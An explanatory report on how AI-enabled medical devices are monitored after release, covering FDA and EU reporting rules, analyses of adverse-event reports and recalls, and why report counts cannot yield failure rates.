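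A plan covers only the changes it specifies, so a plan to add films of diseased bone would not allow the makers to extend the software to children. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* notes that updates outside the plan, and retraining by a hospital on its own data, may require new validation. Hospitals also need to know which version produced each result. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software updates, but records often did not link versions to later safety events.

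### What the law requires after release

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the US rules under which manufacturers, importers and hospitals have to report certain events to FDA. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Most reports are due within 30 days, but the limit is five days when the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Reportable events include those caused by inadequate design, labelling or user error, so an event may have to be reported even if the device had no fault.

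In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to issue field safety notices when they take corrective action. The AI Act will add post-market monitoring for high-risk medical AI, as AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR* explains, but the EU has postponed this and other duties until August 2028. England also requires a clinical safety case, which resembles the SOTIF approach. Laher and colleagues describe the two health-service standards that call for it, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy their products.

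These reporting systems work best for single events. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that assigns an 80% chance of disease to each of 100 patients, of whom only 30 have it. No individual result is clearly wrong, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. The error is visible only across the whole group, and nobody is required to report a group-level error. The hip software's weakness in deformed bone could go unnoticed in the same way, since each missed fracture might look like an isolated chance error.

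### What reports from the field show

FDA publishes the reports it receives in a database called MAUDE. Sebin and Karaman Sebin discuss an analysis of 266 reports that FDA received on machine-learning devices between January 2015 and October 2021. Of these, 16% described actual harm and 66% described a hazard that could have caused harm. The analysis divided the events into problems with the device and problems with its use.

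| Type of problem | Reports | Reports that described harm |
|---|---|---|
| Device | 248 (93%) | 33 (13%) |
| Use | 18 (7%) | 10 (56%) |

Use problems were about four times as likely as malfunctions to involve harm, but this doesn't prove that they are more dangerous. Manufacturers have to report malfunctions that merely could cause serious injury, whereas people may report use problems mainly after someone has been hurt.

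Most of the device problems had little to do with machine learning. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports, many of them for mechanical failures such as a scanner arm that moved without a command. In SOTIF terms, such failures are matters of functional safety. Algorithm errors were the main cause in only 25 reports, and the descriptions rarely show whether the cause was a software bug or a limit of the model.

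Five reports closely fit the SOTIF idea of foreseeable misuse. People having heart attacks used a home heart monitor, which reported a normal rhythm. The device detects certain rhythm disorders but can't detect a heart attack, as its label stated. At least one person delayed seeking help. The manufacturer attributed the events to user error, but a frightened person with chest pain will understandably take a "normal" result as reassurance.

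Babic and colleagues studied a larger set of 943 reports, received from 2010 to 2023. Reporters had classed 91% of the events as malfunctions, but the cause was often different. The largest group of reports concerned a laboratory system that identifies microbes by comparing them with a library of known profiles. Many of its errors seem to have come from gaps in the library. An engineer using SOTIF would call this a functional insufficiency, since the system compared the sample as designed but lacked the right profile. Some reported malfunctions of a blood glucose monitor were user errors, such as using expired test strips.

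Mistakes by the manufacturer's staff caused other incidents. In January 2019, a heart-scan analysis wrongly cleared a patient, who later developed serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The company traced the false result to a mistake by one of its analysts. The report recorded an injury, and only its written description showed that the software had worked properly.

Recalls also mostly involve faults. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 40 of them a total of 113 times, and software was a reason for 75% of the recalls. The examples include programs that were slow to start, lost data or displayed the wrong patient's scan. Only one of the 40 examples clearly describes a device that worked but was not sensitive enough. Functional insufficiencies may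 be rare, but hospitals also probably notice a crashed program much sooner than a slightly raised miss rate.

One recall on the list seems to combine a fault with an insufficiency. Defective reagent packs gave a weak signal, which led a laboratory system to report false negatives. The defect was a malfunction, but the system also apparently treated the weak signal as a negative result when it could have withheld the result. The summary is too short to be certain. If this reading is right, replacing the packs would remove the immediate cause, but the system would remain vulnerable to anything else that weakened the signal.

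Hip software could fail through a similar combination. Lin and colleagues list two products that manufacturers recalled because they could flip images. If such a product sent a mirrored film to the hip software, any resulting failure would come from both a bug in one company's product and a gap in the other's specification. Each company might conclude from its own records that the other was to blame.

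In the most recent recall study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices to look for warning signs of recall. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices (4.8%). Half of these recalls came within 458 days of approval.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
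| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a study had three times the recall rate of those with one, but other factors may explain much of the difference. For example, manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware and only 2.1% of software-only products. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for such factors, the estimated one-year recall risk for a typical device was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, with widely overlapping uncertainty ranges. *PROACTIVE-AI* describes an earlier study that also found more recalls among devices without reported validation. Both analyses used FDA's list of AI devices, so they are not fully independent.

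Ren and colleagues also report that usage problems were the type most often recorded for recalled devices, with 12 of the 43 having them, compared with 11 for software problems and 10 for output problems. These numbers are too close to rank the causes, and one device could have several types of problem. Some of the evidence came from field safety notices, which manufacturers issue when they correct a device. A notice may therefore result from the same decision as the recall, in which case it would not give early warning.

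### Why a count of reports gives no failure rate

None of these studies can measure how often AI devices fail, because the databases don't record how often people use the devices. Suppose FDA receives 40 reports about a device. If hospitals used it a million times and reported every failure, it failed once in 25,000 uses. But if they used it 100,000 times and reported only 1 failure in 50, the same 40 reports would mean 2,000 failures, or one in every 50 uses.

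Babic and colleagues suggest that the companies with the most reports may simply be more diligent. The reports also lack details that might help. The date of the event was missing from about a third of the 943 reports, and its location was missing from all of them. The researchers propose that manufacturers send FDA a quarterly update on changes in training data and conditions of use. These updates would help explain a rise in failures, but regulators would still need the number of uses to calculate a failure rate.

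Reviewing a defined set of uses avoids this problem. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe such a study from 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, where clinicians used a language model for advice. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 encounters, the system fully removed an existing risk. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious adverse events that investigators attributed to the system. The rate of harmful recommendations was therefore a poor guide to the rate of injury, which the researchers could see only because they had counted both.
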